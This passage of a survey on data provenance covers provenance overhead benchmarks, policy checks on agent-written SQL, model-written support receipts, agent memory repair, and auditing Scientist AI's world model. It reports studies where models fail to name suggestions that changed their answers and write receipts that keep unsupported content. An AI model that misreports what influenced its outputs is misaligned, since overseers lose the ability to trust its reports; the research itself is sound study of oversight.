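In *You Say 'What', I Hear 'Where' and 'Why'*, Müller, Dietrich and Grust (2018) measured how much provenance slows a database down, which they call the provenance tax. They used TPC-H, a standard benchmark with 22 business queries over tables of customers, orders and parts.

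Their own method runs each query twice. The first run returns the ordinary answers and logs the decisions behind them, such as which rows matched in a join. The second run replays those decisions but calculates with sets of source cells instead of values. For the exposed town, the log would record that both reports matched the map entry, and the second run would merge the cells of all three rows into one set. The method covers far more of SQL, including recursion, than the positive queries of 2007.

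| Method | What it traces | Mean slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs, by cell | The cells that determined each value | 4.6 times |
| Two runs, by cell | Those cells, and the cells that decided whether the row appears | 9.0 times |
| Two runs, by row | The rows behind each answer | 5.1 times |
| Perm | The rows behind each answer | 18.9 times |

Perm also failed to finish three of the queries within four hours. Its results took up 19 times as much space on average, since it repeats an answer for every derivation. In one query, the answers grew from 2 columns to 62.

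Some of this extra space holds information that the more compact method discards. Perm keeps the two derivations of the town's exposure in separate rows, while Müller and colleagues' sets merge them, as lineage does. The sets can also be too large for anyone to read; one total in the benchmark depended on about 4.5 million cells.

### ProvSQL step by step

ProvSQL's developers first demonstrated it in 2018 and published a full account in 2025. It is an extension that users add to an ordinary copy of PostgreSQL, so it doesn't depend on a modified database engine as Perm did. Suppose the health office uses it for this query:

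```
SELECT DISTINCT town
FROM FoundSolvent JOIN Supplies USING (well)
```

1. *Tokens.* The office turns on provenance for both tables. ProvSQL adds a column to each and gives every row a random identifier, which serves as its token. The three rows get L1, L2 and M.
2. *Rewriting.* Before PostgreSQL plans the query, ProvSQL adds the steps that calculate annotations. The join multiplies them, and DISTINCT adds up those of identical rows. If a query contains an operation that ProvSQL doesn't support, the user gets an error message instead of a wrong annotation.
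3. *Circuit.* While the query runs, each multiplication and addition becomes a node in a stored provenance circuit. This query creates one node for L1 · M, one for L2 · M and one for their sum. The answer carries only the identifier of the sum. ProvSQL computes that identifier from the operation and its inputs, so running the same query again on the same data gives the same identifier.
4. *Evaluation.* Later, the office chooses a semiring and gives each token a value. ProvSQL starts from the tokens and works up through the circuit. If every token has the value 1, the count is 2. If L1 is 0 instead, the count is 1, and the office doesn't have to run the query again.

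To compute a probability, ProvSQL first checks whether each token occurs only once, in which case one pass through the circuit is enough. Here M occurs twice, so ProvSQL tries a second method, which is fast if the circuit is close to a tree. If that fails too, it passes the circuit to a knowledge compiler.

ProvSQL's developers tried storing the circuit in an ordinary database table, but this caused conflicts between queries running at the same time. They also tried shared memory, which was too small for large circuits and could lose them in a crash. ProvSQL now appends new nodes to files outside the database, and the operating system keeps the most frequently used parts in memory.

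### What ProvSQL costs

Sen and colleagues tested ProvSQL on TPC-H data at scale factors 1 to 10, which means databases of about 1 to 10 gigabytes. Only 6 of the 22 TPC-H queries ran unchanged, so they added 5 simplified TPC-H queries and 18 of their own. Overall, a query with provenance took around two to three times as long as the plain query. This ratio stayed about the same as the database grew, but individual queries varied:

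- Queries 6 and 12 had a high overhead, though it stayed below a factor of four.
- Query 9 had no overhead at scale factor 8. The rewriting happened to make PostgreSQL choose a faster plan, which made up for the extra work.
- Query 1 calculates eight totals and averages over the largest table. It ran out of memory above scale factor 2.

Evaluating the stored circuit took about the same time for counts, why-provenance and written-out formulas. Probabilities were harder to compute, but ProvSQL calculated them for 26 of the 29 queries on the smallest database.

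GProM completed 18 of the 29 queries on that database. It ran out of memory on three, and the other eight used operations for which it can't produce semiring annotations. It was generally slower than ProvSQL on the queries it completed, although the times were close on one of the two queries that Sen and colleagues also ran on larger databases.

MayBMS, a probabilistic database from the same period as Perm, did better. It can use safe plans, which ProvSQL does not use. The two systems took similar times on four queries that had no safe plan. Of four queries that had one, MayBMS was faster on three and ProvSQL on the other. MayBMS may have been at a disadvantage, because it runs only on an old operating system, so Sen and colleagues had to run it in a virtual machine with less memory and fewer processor cores.

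ProbLog ran out of memory on the simplest of the 18 new queries. On a database a tenth of the size, it still hadn't finished after five hours. It loads the data into main memory and lacks the query planning that databases use for speed.

### A benchmark that ranks ProvSQL last

Pintor, Costa and Moreira (2025), in *A DBMS-independent approach for capturing provenance polynomials through query rewriting*, compared ProvSQL, Perm and GProM with their own system, DataProv, on all 22 TPC-H queries. ProvSQL ran only six of the queries and was the slowest system on those six. On queries without subqueries, the other three systems usually took about as long as the database did without provenance.

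The choice of queries explains part of the disagreement. The six TPC-H queries that ProvSQL can run unchanged all compute totals or other aggregates. Sen and colleagues classify GProM as unable to handle such queries, because it returns the rows behind a total without showing how they combine. Pintor and colleagues did time GProM on aggregate queries, where it does less work than ProvSQL. Sen and colleagues compared the two systems' speed only on queries without aggregates.

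The studies also seem to have timed different outputs. ProvSQL normally returns a short identifier for each answer and leaves the rest of the provenance in the circuit, while DataProv writes the whole polynomial as text in an extra column. Pintor and colleagues found that the two systems' annotations were about the same size, which suggests that they had ProvSQL write out its formulas too. They suspect that the functions ProvSQL calls inside the database slow it down, but they didn't time recording the provenance separately from writing it out.

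Pintor and colleagues were able to test Perm, despite its age, by extracting its rewritten queries and running them directly on PostgreSQL 16. On queries with subqueries, Perm exceeded the ten-minute limit several times, even with a database of only 100 megabytes. DataProv was usually faster, but it writes polynomials as text, which can become too long to store. For query 22 on the 1-gigabyte database, a single annotation exceeded PostgreSQL's 1-gigabyte limit for a text value.

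Recording provenance for totals can also stop DataProv from filtering rows. Its strict version replaces each total with an expression such as L1 ⊗ 20 + L2 ⊗ 10. PostgreSQL can't compare this text with a number, so a query for totals above 25 has to keep the rows that fail that condition too. A second version stores the ordinary total beside the expression and uses it to filter the rows. This version completed two queries on the larger database that the strict version couldn't.

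An office that records provenance for every query but inspects few answers would do better to store it as a circuit than as written-out polynomials. The advantage is smaller if the office wants to read every polynomial immediately.

### Enforcing policies without storing provenance

AI agents now write and run database queries for users. Summers and Wu (2026), in *Data Flow Control*, point out that such a query can do what the user wanted and still break a rule. Their main example is an agent that turns a user's receipts into business expenses for a tax return. Three policies apply: every expense must come from a real row in the table of receipts, no more than 50% of a meal may count as a business expense, and only people with special permission may see results that come from a single user's receipts.

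Each policy specifies the tables it covers, a condition on the source rows behind an answer, and what happens if the condition fails, such as dropping the answer or cancelling the query. The condition can't refer to the shape of the annotation, because the shape depends on the plan the database chooses. For example, the exposed town's annotation could be L1 · M + L2 · M, which contains four tokens, or (L1 + L2) · M, which contains three. Summers and Wu therefore define conditions on the terms of the multiplied-out polynomial, which are the same under both plans.

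One could enforce such a policy by recording the full provenance, checking it and throwing it away. Passant, the system in the paper, calculates only what the condition needs. Suppose the health office lets an agent publish a town's name only if at least two different reports support its exposure. Passant could add the condition to the query like this:

```
SELECT town
FROM FoundSolvent JOIN Supplies USING (well)
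GROUP BY town
HAVING COUNT(DISTINCT report) >= 2
```

The database counts the reports as it computes the results, without building a polynomial. By the factorization theorem, the counts are the same as if it had built the polynomial and then evaluated it.

Summers and Wu tested this on TPC-H queries without "not", at scale factor 10, with a policy that every answer satisfies, so no rows were dropped. Dropping rows would have made the queries faster and hidden some of the overhead.

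| Method | Added running time |
|---|---|
| Passant | Less than 10%, except on query 4 |
| Recording provenance inside the database engine | 300% to 700% on queries 1 and 6 |
| Rewriting queries as Perm does | 2,000% to 75,000% on queries 7 and 9 |

Query 4 checks only whether a matching row exists, so a database can normally stop at the first match, but Passant has to examine every match. In a smaller test on five database systems, the average overhead was close to zero.

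The overhead stays low even with many policies of the same kind. If a million users each set a minimum number of people whose data a result must combine, Passant only has to check the highest minimum. In a test with up to a million such policies, the running time stayed constant.

Passant saves time by not keeping a record. If the laboratory later withdraws report 1, the office can't use Passant's output to find the towns whose publication depended on it. The policies also check only where data came from inside the database. An expense may come from a real row in the receipts table even if the receipt is forged. The current version covers one query at a time and doesn't support negation or recursion, so it can't follow data that an agent reads with one query and writes back with another.

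### Costs for long chains of inference

TPC-H queries aren't recursive, and the longest query in ProvSQL's benchmark joins eight tables, so every answer is only a few steps from the base facts. In a large knowledge base, conclusions become premises for further conclusions, and each step can add more alternative derivations.

In *Enriching Ontology-based Data Access with Provenance*, Calvanese, Lanti and colleagues (2019) built and tested OntoProv, a system on top of ProvSQL that uses an ontology to answer questions. For example, an ontology might include the statement that anyone who heads a city's government is a mayor. Before searching the database, OntoProv rewrites a question about mayors into SQL that also retrieves heads of city governments. It gives tokens to the ontology's statements as well as to the database rows.

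With an empty ontology, provenance added little. A set of nine queries about a million products took 364 seconds instead of 326. With a complex ontology about oil extraction, many queries reached the 40-minute limit, so Calvanese and colleagues asked for the provenance of one answer at a time:

| Time for one answer | Number of queries |
|---|---|
| Under 10 seconds | 7 |
| 4 to 8 minutes | 2 |
| 20 to 24 minutes | 3 |

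With ten times as much data, the three slowest queries also reached the limit. Explaining a single answer to one of the two queries in the middle row took more than seven minutes, while the system without provenance returned all the answers in 3.2 seconds.

The ordinary system is fast because it removes redundant ways of finding the same answer. OntoProv has to keep them because each may be a separate derivation. The SQL for one query contained 13 unions without provenance and 369 with it. The overhead of recording provenance can therefore be much higher for a knowledge base with many general rules than for ordinary database queries.

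None of these studies measures the overhead of keeping all the minimal support sets for a large recursive knowledge base. Soufflé's factor of 1.27 comes from large recursive programs, but it doesn't include the work of finding every support set. The 2025 account of ProvSQL lists recursive queries as future work. ProvSQL has since added some support for them, but the benchmark doesn't cover such queries.

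The benchmark also doesn't measure how ProvSQL's circuit grows over time. The circuit has a node for every row and every operation in a query, and ProvSQL doesn't normally delete nodes. In a knowledge base that derives new conclusions every day, the circuit would keep growing even if the number of base facts stayed the same.

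## Support records written by language models

A Datalog engine applies the rules itself, so it can record support by logging each application. Suppose the health office instead gives the two laboratory reports and the map to a language model, and the model writes that the town is exposed. The model applied no rule that software could log. The office can store the prompt, which shows that the model received three documents, but not whether it used the second report or would have reached the same conclusion without it.

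The office can ask the model to write a *receipt*, which is a support record for the model's own output. If the receipt for the town's exposure lists {L1, M} and {L2, M}, software can use it just like an annotation. Unlike an annotation, which follows from the rules, a receipt is more text from the model and may be wrong.

### Receipts for a knowledge graph

Choudhary (2026), in *Keep Your Receipts*, tested how often receipts are wrong. The paper is a single-author preprint for a workshop at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. Its main experiment uses a knowledge graph, a network of facts that an AI agent can search as its memory. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet built the graph from 300 abstracts of cancer research, 61 of them from retracted papers. The graph has 24,381 items:

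- 2,784 claims that the model extracted from the abstracts
- 165 merges, in which the model decided that two names, such as MAPK and ERK, refer to the same thing
- 21,373 edges that follow from the claims and merges by fixed axioms
- 59 summaries of groups of related entities

The model had to write each receipt in the same call that created the item. A receipt lists up to eight claimed support sets, in the form of de Kleer's label, so software can work out the effect of a withdrawal by comparing sets. This took 1 to 21 milliseconds for the whole graph and required no further calls to the model.

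Choudhary tried two deletions. The first removed every statement in the 61 retracted abstracts. The second removed every statement, from any abstract, that used a type of relation judged unsound.

An audit then graded the receipts of all merges and summaries that mentioned deleted evidence. It showed the model its earlier conclusion together with the surviving evidence and asked five times whether the model would still reach that conclusion. An item stood if it got four or five yes answers and fell if it got none or one. Items with two or three were undecided and are excluded from the percentages below.

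| Receipt | Deletion | Items decided | Agrees with audit | Wrongly keeps the item | Wrongly deletes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | Retracted papers | 19 | 68% | 21% | 11% |
| Merge | Unsound relation | 26 | 85% | 12% | 4% |
| Summary, flat | Retracted papers | 6 | 33% | 67% | 0% |
| Summary, flat | Unsound relation | 22 | 36% | 64% | 0% |
| Summary, one receipt per sentence | Retracted papers | 61 sentences | 100% | 0% | 0% |
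| Summary, one receipt per sentence | Unsound relation | 121 sentences | 88% | 4% | 8% |

Most errors in the merge receipts, and all errors in the flat summary receipts, kept content that the model no longer produced from the surviving evidence. For example, the receipt for a summary about the gene AIM2 listed a support set that the retraction didn't affect, but the model didn't reproduce the summary in any of its five attempts. Such errors are easy to miss because the graph still returns the summary.

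Because six summaries are too few for a reliable percentage, Choudhary ran ten more deletions, each removing a random 10% of the abstracts. Receipts wrongly kept 18% of 238 merges and 41% of 109 summaries. The graph has only 59 summaries, so the 109 must include some of them more than once. In a graph built from 150 US Supreme Court opinions, merge receipts agreed with the audit 80% and 76% of the time under the two kinds of deletion, while flat summary receipts agreed 44% and 13% of the time.

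The size of the problem depends on the model. When Claude Opus built the cancer graph, its flat summary receipts wrongly kept 8% of summaries after the retraction, compared with 67% for Sonnet. After the other deletion, the figures were 50% for Opus and 64% for Sonnet.

The audit examines an item only if its receipt lists deleted evidence. If the model relied on a retracted abstract but left it out of the receipt, the item stays in the graph untested.

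### Why the flat summary receipts failed

For summaries, the model was prompted to state which facts each sentence rested on. The software then stored all the answers in one list and treated each entry as sufficient for the whole summary, so it recorded facts that were used together as if they were alternatives.

Suppose a summary reads "The well is contaminated. It supplies the town." The first sentence requires either of two reports, L1 or L2, and the second requires the map, M, so the summary requires (L1 + L2)M. A flat receipt lists {L1}, {L2} and {M} as alternatives, which amounts to L1 + L2 + M. If the office withdraws the map, {L1} and {L2} remain on the receipt, so the whole summary stays, including the sentence about the town, which no longer has support.

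Choudhary tested this explanation by changing only the form of the receipt. When the prompt asked for sets that each supported the whole summary, no receipt caused a summary to be wrongly kept. But the model now rarely listed alternative sets, so cleanup removed almost every summary affected by the deletion.

With one receipt per sentence, the cleanup could remove only the sentences that the audit rejected, which preserved at least part of 33 of the 35 affected summaries. This format also led Sonnet to write more and shorter sentences, going from 181 averaging 16 words to 857 averaging 7. Most of the new sentences relied on a single statement. Choudhary leaves open whether readers would want such summaries.

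Deleting every sentence that mentioned a removed source would have agreed with the audit almost as often as using the receipts did. After the retraction, the audit rejected all 61 sentences it could decide, so this simple rule would have scored 100%, the same as the receipts. After the other deletion, the audit rejected 103 of 121, so the rule would have scored 85%, compared with 88% for the receipts. Using the receipts also wrongly deleted 10 of the 18 sentences that were still supported. Most of the benefit therefore came from knowing which sources belonged to which sentence. These results provide little evidence that the model can correctly list *alternative* support for a sentence.

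Search results show how much the alternatives were worth. Choudhary ran 300 searches and counted those whose top ten results included an item that the audit had rejected:

| Cleanup after the deletion | Retracted papers | Unsound relation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2% | 36.8% |
| Delete only claims that have lost all their sources | 28.0% | 36.8% |
| Follow all receipts | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| Follow merge receipts, delete every affected summary | 0.4% | 0.8% |

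According to Choudhary, the second row shows what existing systems do. Deleting every item with any withdrawn source brought both figures to zero, but lost up to 1.6 percentage points of the results that the searches should have returned. On this graph, a plain list of sources for each item provided nearly all the benefit, and recording alternative support preserved a little more valid content. The receipts cost an estimated 30 cents for the whole graph.

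### What the model would say and what the sources support

The audit tests whether the model would still produce an item, which Choudhary calls *liveness*. This differs from *groundedness*, which is whether the remaining sources support the item. An item can be live without being grounded if the model learned it in training. If the training data included a news story about the contaminated well, the model might still write that the well is contaminated after the laboratory withdrew both reports. The audit would count the conclusion as standing, even though no remaining document supports it.

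Liveness is a reasonable test for maintaining a graph because it estimates what the graph would contain if the withdrawn source had never existed, but it is the wrong test when a person has a legal right to have their data erased or when an official wants to know what the evidence shows.

Sonnet, the model that audited the receipts, had also written them. Choudhary had Claude Opus grade the same 82 items, and it agreed with Sonnet on just over 90% of the decided ones. The result is therefore unlikely to be specific to one model, but both models come from Anthropic and may share background knowledge.

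A second check hid the earlier conclusion, in case seeing it had encouraged the model to repeat it. With the conclusion hidden, both models accepted more merges rather than fewer when asked whether two names meant the same thing, apparently because they judged from the names and from what they already knew. A test of groundedness would have to prevent models from judging this way. Choudhary says that people could check the affected items by hand at this scale, but nobody has done so.

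Some failures occur in the software that calls the model. During the study, this software stored a usage-limit message as the answer to 1,123 prompts, and two builds then produced graphs with no extracted facts. A simple check for empty graphs caught the fault. The audit would have missed it because it grades the model's decisions and would have treated the stored message as one of them.

### Rebuilding the graph as a check

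Language models usually sample their answers, so the same prompt can produce different text each time. Rebuilding the graph without the retracted papers and comparing the two versions is therefore not a safe substitute for support records, because some differences may come from sampling rather than from the retractions. Delete-and-rederive has a similar problem, since it assumes that applying a rule again gives the same result.

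Choudhary built the graph twice from the same 300 abstracts. The two versions differed in 29,475 items, counting those found in only one of them, whereas leaving out the 61 retracted papers changed 6,248 items. Most of the differences between the two versions were in edges, because one changed claim can alter many edges that follow from it. But the two versions also differed in 3,294 claims, while leaving out the retracted papers changed 506, and they had no summaries in common.

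The retraction figure is probably low because that build reused stored answers for unchanged prompts. An independent build would presumably have shown the random variation too. Someone comparing two fresh builds couldn't tell which differences the retraction had caused. A model that always gave the same answer to the same prompt would avoid this problem. The audit reduces it by testing one item at a time and repeating each test.

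### Do models know what influenced them?

Writing support records for a graph is a special case of reporting what influenced an answer. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can report when a user's suggestion changed their answer. The model answered a question that came with a suggestion, and ended with a line naming any information it had relied on. It then answered the same question four times without the suggestion. The suggestion counted as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when it saw the suggestion, and at most once in the four runs without it.

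Zhou and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which averages how often a model names a suggestion that changed its answer and how often it leaves out one that made no difference. Guessing scores 0.50. Eleven leading models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine of them named the suggestion in at most 31% of the cases where it had changed their answer. GPT-5 mini named it in 71% of those cases, but also in 65% of the cases where it had made no difference.

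Zhou and colleagues took four open models' own answers, replaced only the last line with the result of the removal test, and trained the models on the corrected answers. This training raised balanced accuracy to between 0.85 and 0.90. A model trained to admit the influence in its reasoning scored 0.74 there but only 0.50 in the answer that the user sees. Training on user suggestions alone made reports about other sources, such as retrieved documents, less accurate.

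A removal test of this kind can't replace a list of support sets. Suppose a model concludes from two reports that the well is contaminated, and either report would be enough. Removing either report alone doesn't change the answer, so neither counts as influential. The correct last line would be "none", although the model needs at least one of them. The experiments never tested this case, because whenever a prompt contained several pieces of information, those pieces pointed to different answers.

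### Agents that act on old conclusions

AI agents also keep notes from one conversation to the next, and those notes can remain after their evidence becomes invalid. Some repair systems assume that the agent has recorded every dependency. With complete records, the system in *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) cut the exposure of later tasks to invalid notes from 70–94% to zero. *MemTX* (2026) also follows recorded dependencies and acknowledges that it never repairs unrecorded derivations.

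Other systems differ in how they obtain and use the dependencies. Three come from papers with the same first author, Yiqi Wang, but take different approaches.

In *PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark supplies the dependencies. A model decides whether new evidence replaces an old note, and fixed rules then mark the notes that depend on the old one as doubtful or as only of historical interest. In a test with 100 cases and 300 questions, PACMI answered 99% of the questions correctly and the best competitor answered 90%.

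Little of this advantage came from following dependencies. Without that step, PACMI made 11 errors instead of 3, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.0574). Removing a separate step that corrects outdated assumptions in the question had a much larger effect, lowering accuracy to 83%. PACMI also does not represent alternative support. If either of two reports would be enough to support a conclusion, PACMI still treats the conclusion as doubtful when one of them fails. The benchmark does not test for this.

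**Tether.** *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that publishes software. A library passes verification because a component it uses passed, and the component passed because its signing key was valid. When someone revokes the key, the announcement names only the key. The agent's note that the library passed was true when written, but it doesn't mention the key.

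Tether has the model list what each verdict depends on when it records the verdict, while that information is still in the conversation. Later, a program follows these links through the whole memory and marks a verdict as unsettled if anything it depends on, directly or indirectly, has failed or has a newer version. The agent must then rerun the verification tool. In simulated histories, an agent with ordinary notes published 62% of the objects that had failed because of something they depended on. With Tether, it published 0.3% of them and ran 37% fewer checks than an agent that verified everything.

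Those results depend on users stating a dependency in the same session as the verification. The share of failing objects that the agent published rose to 9.4% when users stated the dependency in an earlier session, and to 22.1% when they stated it later. Missing links explain nearly all of this, since the agent published 40 of the 81 failing objects with incomplete links and 1 of the 370 with complete links. Weaker models also missed more links and more announcements of failures, and with one of them the agent published 30% of failing objects.

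Tether treats all support as joint, meaning that a conclusion needs every piece of its evidence. This suits software, where one bad component is enough to make a library fail. For the contaminated well, withdrawing report 1 would put the conclusion in doubt even though report 2 still supports it. That would lead to an unnecessary check, but not a wrong answer.

*A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents StateGraph, which does consider alternative support. StateGraph looks for pairs of notes that may be connected and uses a model to judge whether the second would still hold without the first. When the first note no longer holds, the model also looks for other evidence that supports the second. In a test with 50 cases, StateGraph invalidated 5.2% of the notes that should have survived, compared with 21% without the search for other support.

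Its record of dependencies was much less accurate, scoring 61.7% on a measure that penalizes both missed and false links. Even human annotators agreed only moderately on the type of dependency, with a kappa of 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The paper doesn't report how many times each test was run, because the records are incomplete.

In *TRACE*, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study an agent that leaves a team and returns after the others have changed the plan. If the destination has changed, an old train recommendation is useless, even though nobody has said so. When the agent returns, one model call looks for events that may have undermined its notes, and another decides whether they did. TRACE therefore doesn't need a stored link between the recommendation and the destination.

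On a benchmark of such unstated changes, TRACE's accuracy was 52%, 89% and 54% with three models, compared with 30%, 70% and 27% for the best of five simpler methods. It used about 2.3 times as many tokens. On a smaller test, a system called CUPMem, which revises its notes whenever new information arrives, scored 81% against TRACE's 59% but used four times as many tokens as TRACE. When the changes were stated, TRACE had no consistent advantage.

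### Who decides that a belief has lost its support?

| System | Source of the dependencies | What decides that support is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Choudhary's receipts | The model, when it creates an item | A program, using the receipts that passed the audit |
| PACMI | The benchmark's annotations | Fixed rules, once a model has identified the outdated note |
| Tether | The model, when it records a verdict | A program raises the doubt, and a verification tool settles it |
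| StateGraph | A model, from the history of conversations | A model judges the remaining support, and fixed rules apply the judgment |
| TRACE | A model, when the agent returns | A second model call |

A program has an advantage because it can search the whole memory. A model has only the notes that the system retrieves for it, which may not include the announcement about the key. In Tether's tests, when an agent with ordinary notes had no record of the failed item and decided without a check, it published 645 of 657 failing objects. Careful reasoning would not have helped, because nothing available to the agent distinguished a sound verdict from an outdated one.

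The reason to use a language model is that many dependencies are never written down. Tether, for example, would keep the train recommendation unless somebody had linked it to the destination. But a model's judgment is hard to check. In StateGraph, the same model proposes a link, verifies it and looks for other support, so one misunderstanding can affect all three steps. TRACE's accuracy fell from 73% to 43% as absences grew longer.

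The published results don't settle the question, because each system was evaluated on its own test. Every dependency is explicit in Tether's histories, while TRACE does best where the dependency is only implied. It makes sense to have a program follow stated links and to treat a model's judgment about unstated ones as a reason to check again. Tether's design comes closest to this, but it needs a verification tool that gives a reliable answer. For a contaminated well, the health office can get such an answer only by taking another sample.

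### Noticing a change and correcting the conclusion

A memory system that detects every change may still not recover the right answer. *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with facts that depend on a person's own definitions, such as defining an "important contact" as anyone with a certain number of one-off meetings in a recent period. After the person changed a definition, a system that never detected the change gave the right answer for 7.5% of the affected facts, compared with 6.7% for a system that detected nearly every change and had the model work out the answer again.

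The four open models in the study correctly recalculated at most 25% of the changed facts of this kind. Exact calculation from the records was correct for at least 91% of them. Stronger Claude models came close to that when they were given all the relevant records.

A list of the evidence a model cited also cannot include records created later. Xu and colleagues used such lists to decide when a fact needed updating, which caught every change of definition but missed new records that became relevant. For example, a new meeting can make someone an important contact. Choudhary's receipts have the same limit, since they show what to remove after a withdrawal but not which summaries have become incomplete.

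The open models did much better when they wrote a short program for each definition and software ran it on the records. This closed most of the gap to exact calculation. It also removes much of the need for receipts, because software can trace which records a program used, just as it does for a database query. The model could still misread the definition, but an auditor can inspect the program and rerun it.

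## Auditing what supports a world model's conclusions

A world model is a system's representation of what the world is like and how it works, which the system uses to draw conclusions. The health office's two rules and three facts form a very small one. A larger one might predict whether a drug is toxic, or whether an AI agent's next action will cause harm, and people would act on its predictions. One possible safeguard is an audit, in which an overseer inspects the data that support a conclusion and tests what would change without them before anyone relies on it.

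The overseer can do this exactly for the exposed town, because the annotation (L1 + L2)M contains every support set. Published designs for large world models allow only a less exact version.

### What an overseer could inspect in Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors proposed the best-known of these designs, Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They worry that AI systems trained to pursue goals may end up pursuing harmful ones, so Scientist AI would have no goals and would only answer questions. Its world model generates theories, written as cause-and-effect statements in natural or formal language, to explain the observed data. A neural network called the inference machine then uses the theories to estimate how probable an answer is.

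The system weights each theory by how well it predicts the data and how briefly it can be stated, so 10 extra bits of description make a theory's prior probability 1,024 times smaller. In principle, the probability of an answer is the weighted average of its probabilities under all theories, but the inference machine approximates this average.

The 2025 plan aims to let a user question any part of a justification and receive a more detailed one. The direct answer is often more precise but, according to the plan, "will generally remain uninterpretable". The plan compares this to a physicist who knows the equations for flowing water but judges by intuition how a stream will move. The plan never uses the word "provenance", and the explanations it describes give causes but not the observations that led the system to believe in those causes.

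*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, several of whom work at LawZero, a nonprofit Bengio founded, sets out a later version in more detail. Every training record is either a factual observation, such as a direct measurement or a proven theorem, or a *communication act*, which records that a named source said something, with the venue and time. For example, a claim from the Flat Earth Society's website is recorded as something the society stated in 2025, and the system has to estimate whether the claim is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains that contested claims enter the data only as facts about who said what.

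The office's first report would probably become "Laboratory 1 reported solvent in the well", with a date. "The well contains solvent" would be a separate, unobserved statement. This is more careful than the Datalog version, which assumes the report is true.

A network called the Predictor estimates the probabilities. It can answer directly or use an Explainer, a second model that proposes unobserved statements relevant to the question. The Predictor estimates how likely these statements are to be true, and the system averages the Predictor's answers over several sets of statements. If the question involves somebody's claim, the Explainer must include a statement about whether that claim is true. The user can receive the proposed statements as an explanation trace.

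For the town, a trace might contain "the well contains solvent" and "the well supplies the town", each with a probability. The trace looks a little like a derivation tree, but it consists of hypotheses, whereas a derivation tree ends in base facts. Bengio and colleagues argue that training would penalise a plausible rationale that doesn't support its conclusion. But if the Predictor gives "the well contains solvent" a probability of 0.96, the overseer can't tell from the trace whether that probability comes from report 1, report 2 or thousands of records about other wells.

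The source metadata would be a good basis for a support record, but the paper's definitions of the data format and the Explainer don't connect a probability to particular training records. Neither definition mentions provenance, and *The Case for Scientist AI* doesn't either. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that the network might hold beliefs it can't put into words, and these would never appear in a trace.

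Much of the system still has to be built. The 2026 paper states requirements for sorting the training data but gives no complete algorithm. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia, which LawZero plans to use to train and evaluate core components at scale. The 2025 proposal also doesn't explicitly define the scope of its world model, which may include people's social and mental lives (*AI and World Models*, 2026).

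### Questions an overseer can compute

With a complete support record, an overseer can get exact answers to four questions:

- Does the conclusion survive the withdrawal of a given fact?
- Does it rest on a single fact or source?
- What is the smallest set of withdrawals that defeats it?
- How much does each fact contribute?

Setting a fact's token to false answers the first question, and doing this for each fact in turn answers the second. In the town example, M is the only fact whose withdrawal defeats the conclusion. These answers can be wrong if the record is incomplete. A receipt written by a language model may omit a source, and a system that keeps only the most probable derivation would make report 1 look indispensable.

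The smallest set of evidence whose withdrawal removes the conclusion that the town is exposed is also {M}. If the overseer has checked the map and no longer doubts it, M becomes 1 and the annotation becomes L1 + L2, so the smallest set is {L1, L2}. Database researchers call the size of the smallest set the *resilience* of the result.

Counting support sets is a poor way to estimate resilience. In the network with 20 stages of pumping stations, the conclusion that a given station in the last stage is contaminated has 524,288 support sets. Withdrawing the records of the two pipes that lead into that station defeats all of them, even if nobody doubts that the well is contaminated.

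For pipe networks like this one, finding the smallest set is a minimum-cut problem, which standard algorithms solve quickly. In general the problem is NP-hard, because one has to choose facts so that every support set loses at least one member. It can be hard even for a short rule without recursion. Suppose the office reports a conflict of interest if any laboratory tests a well that supplies a town that funds the laboratory:

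```
Conflict() :- Tests(l, w), Supplies(w, t), Funds(t, l)
```

In 2015, Freire, Gatterbauer, Immerman and Meliou proved that, for rules with this triangular pattern, it is NP-hard to find the smallest number of records that would have to be wrong for there to be no conflict anywhere. Without the condition about funding, the problem is solvable in polynomial time. Their result classifies every single-rule query that uses no relation twice as easy or hard.

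An overseer can still bound the number of facts that must be withdrawn to remove a conclusion, by picking support sets that share no facts with each other until no more can be found. If this gives five sets, at least five facts must be withdrawn, because each set must lose a fact and no fact belongs to two of them. Withdrawing every fact in all five sets is enough, since any surviving support set would have been picked as a sixth. Each support set for the conflict rule has three facts, so the minimum is between 5 and 15.

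### How much each fact contributes

Database researchers have borrowed two measures of contribution, one from the philosophy of causation and one from game theory.

A fact's *responsibility* for a conclusion, a measure Meliou and colleagues applied to databases in 2010, is 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other facts one must withdraw so that the conclusion still holds but would fail without that fact. The conclusion that the town is exposed already fails without M, so k is 0 and M has responsibility 1. Withdrawing L1 defeats the conclusion only if L2 is already gone, and vice versa, so each has responsibility 1/2.

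The *Shapley value* comes from a method for dividing a group's winnings among its members. In 2020, Livshits, Bertossi and colleagues studied how to compute it for facts in a database. Imagine adding the facts to an empty database in random order. When the rules contain no "not", a fact's Shapley value is the probability that the conclusion first follows at the moment this fact arrives. The town has six possible orders:

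| Order | Fact that completes a derivation |
|---|---|
| M, L1, L2 | L1 |
| M, L2, L1 | L2 |
| L1, M, L2 | M |
| L2, M, L1 | M |
| L1, L2, M | M |
| L2, L1, M | M |

M therefore has a Shapley value of 4/6, or 2/3, and each report has 1/6. Here are both measures for the four conclusions that share the flat list L1, L2, M:

| What the conclusion needs | Smallest defeating set | Responsibility of L1, L2, M | Shapley value of L1, L2, M |
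|---|---|---|---|
| Either report, together with the map | {M} | 1/2, 1/2, 1 | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 |
| Both reports and the map | any one fact | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Any one of the three | all three facts | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Report 1, with either report 2 or the map | {L1} | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |

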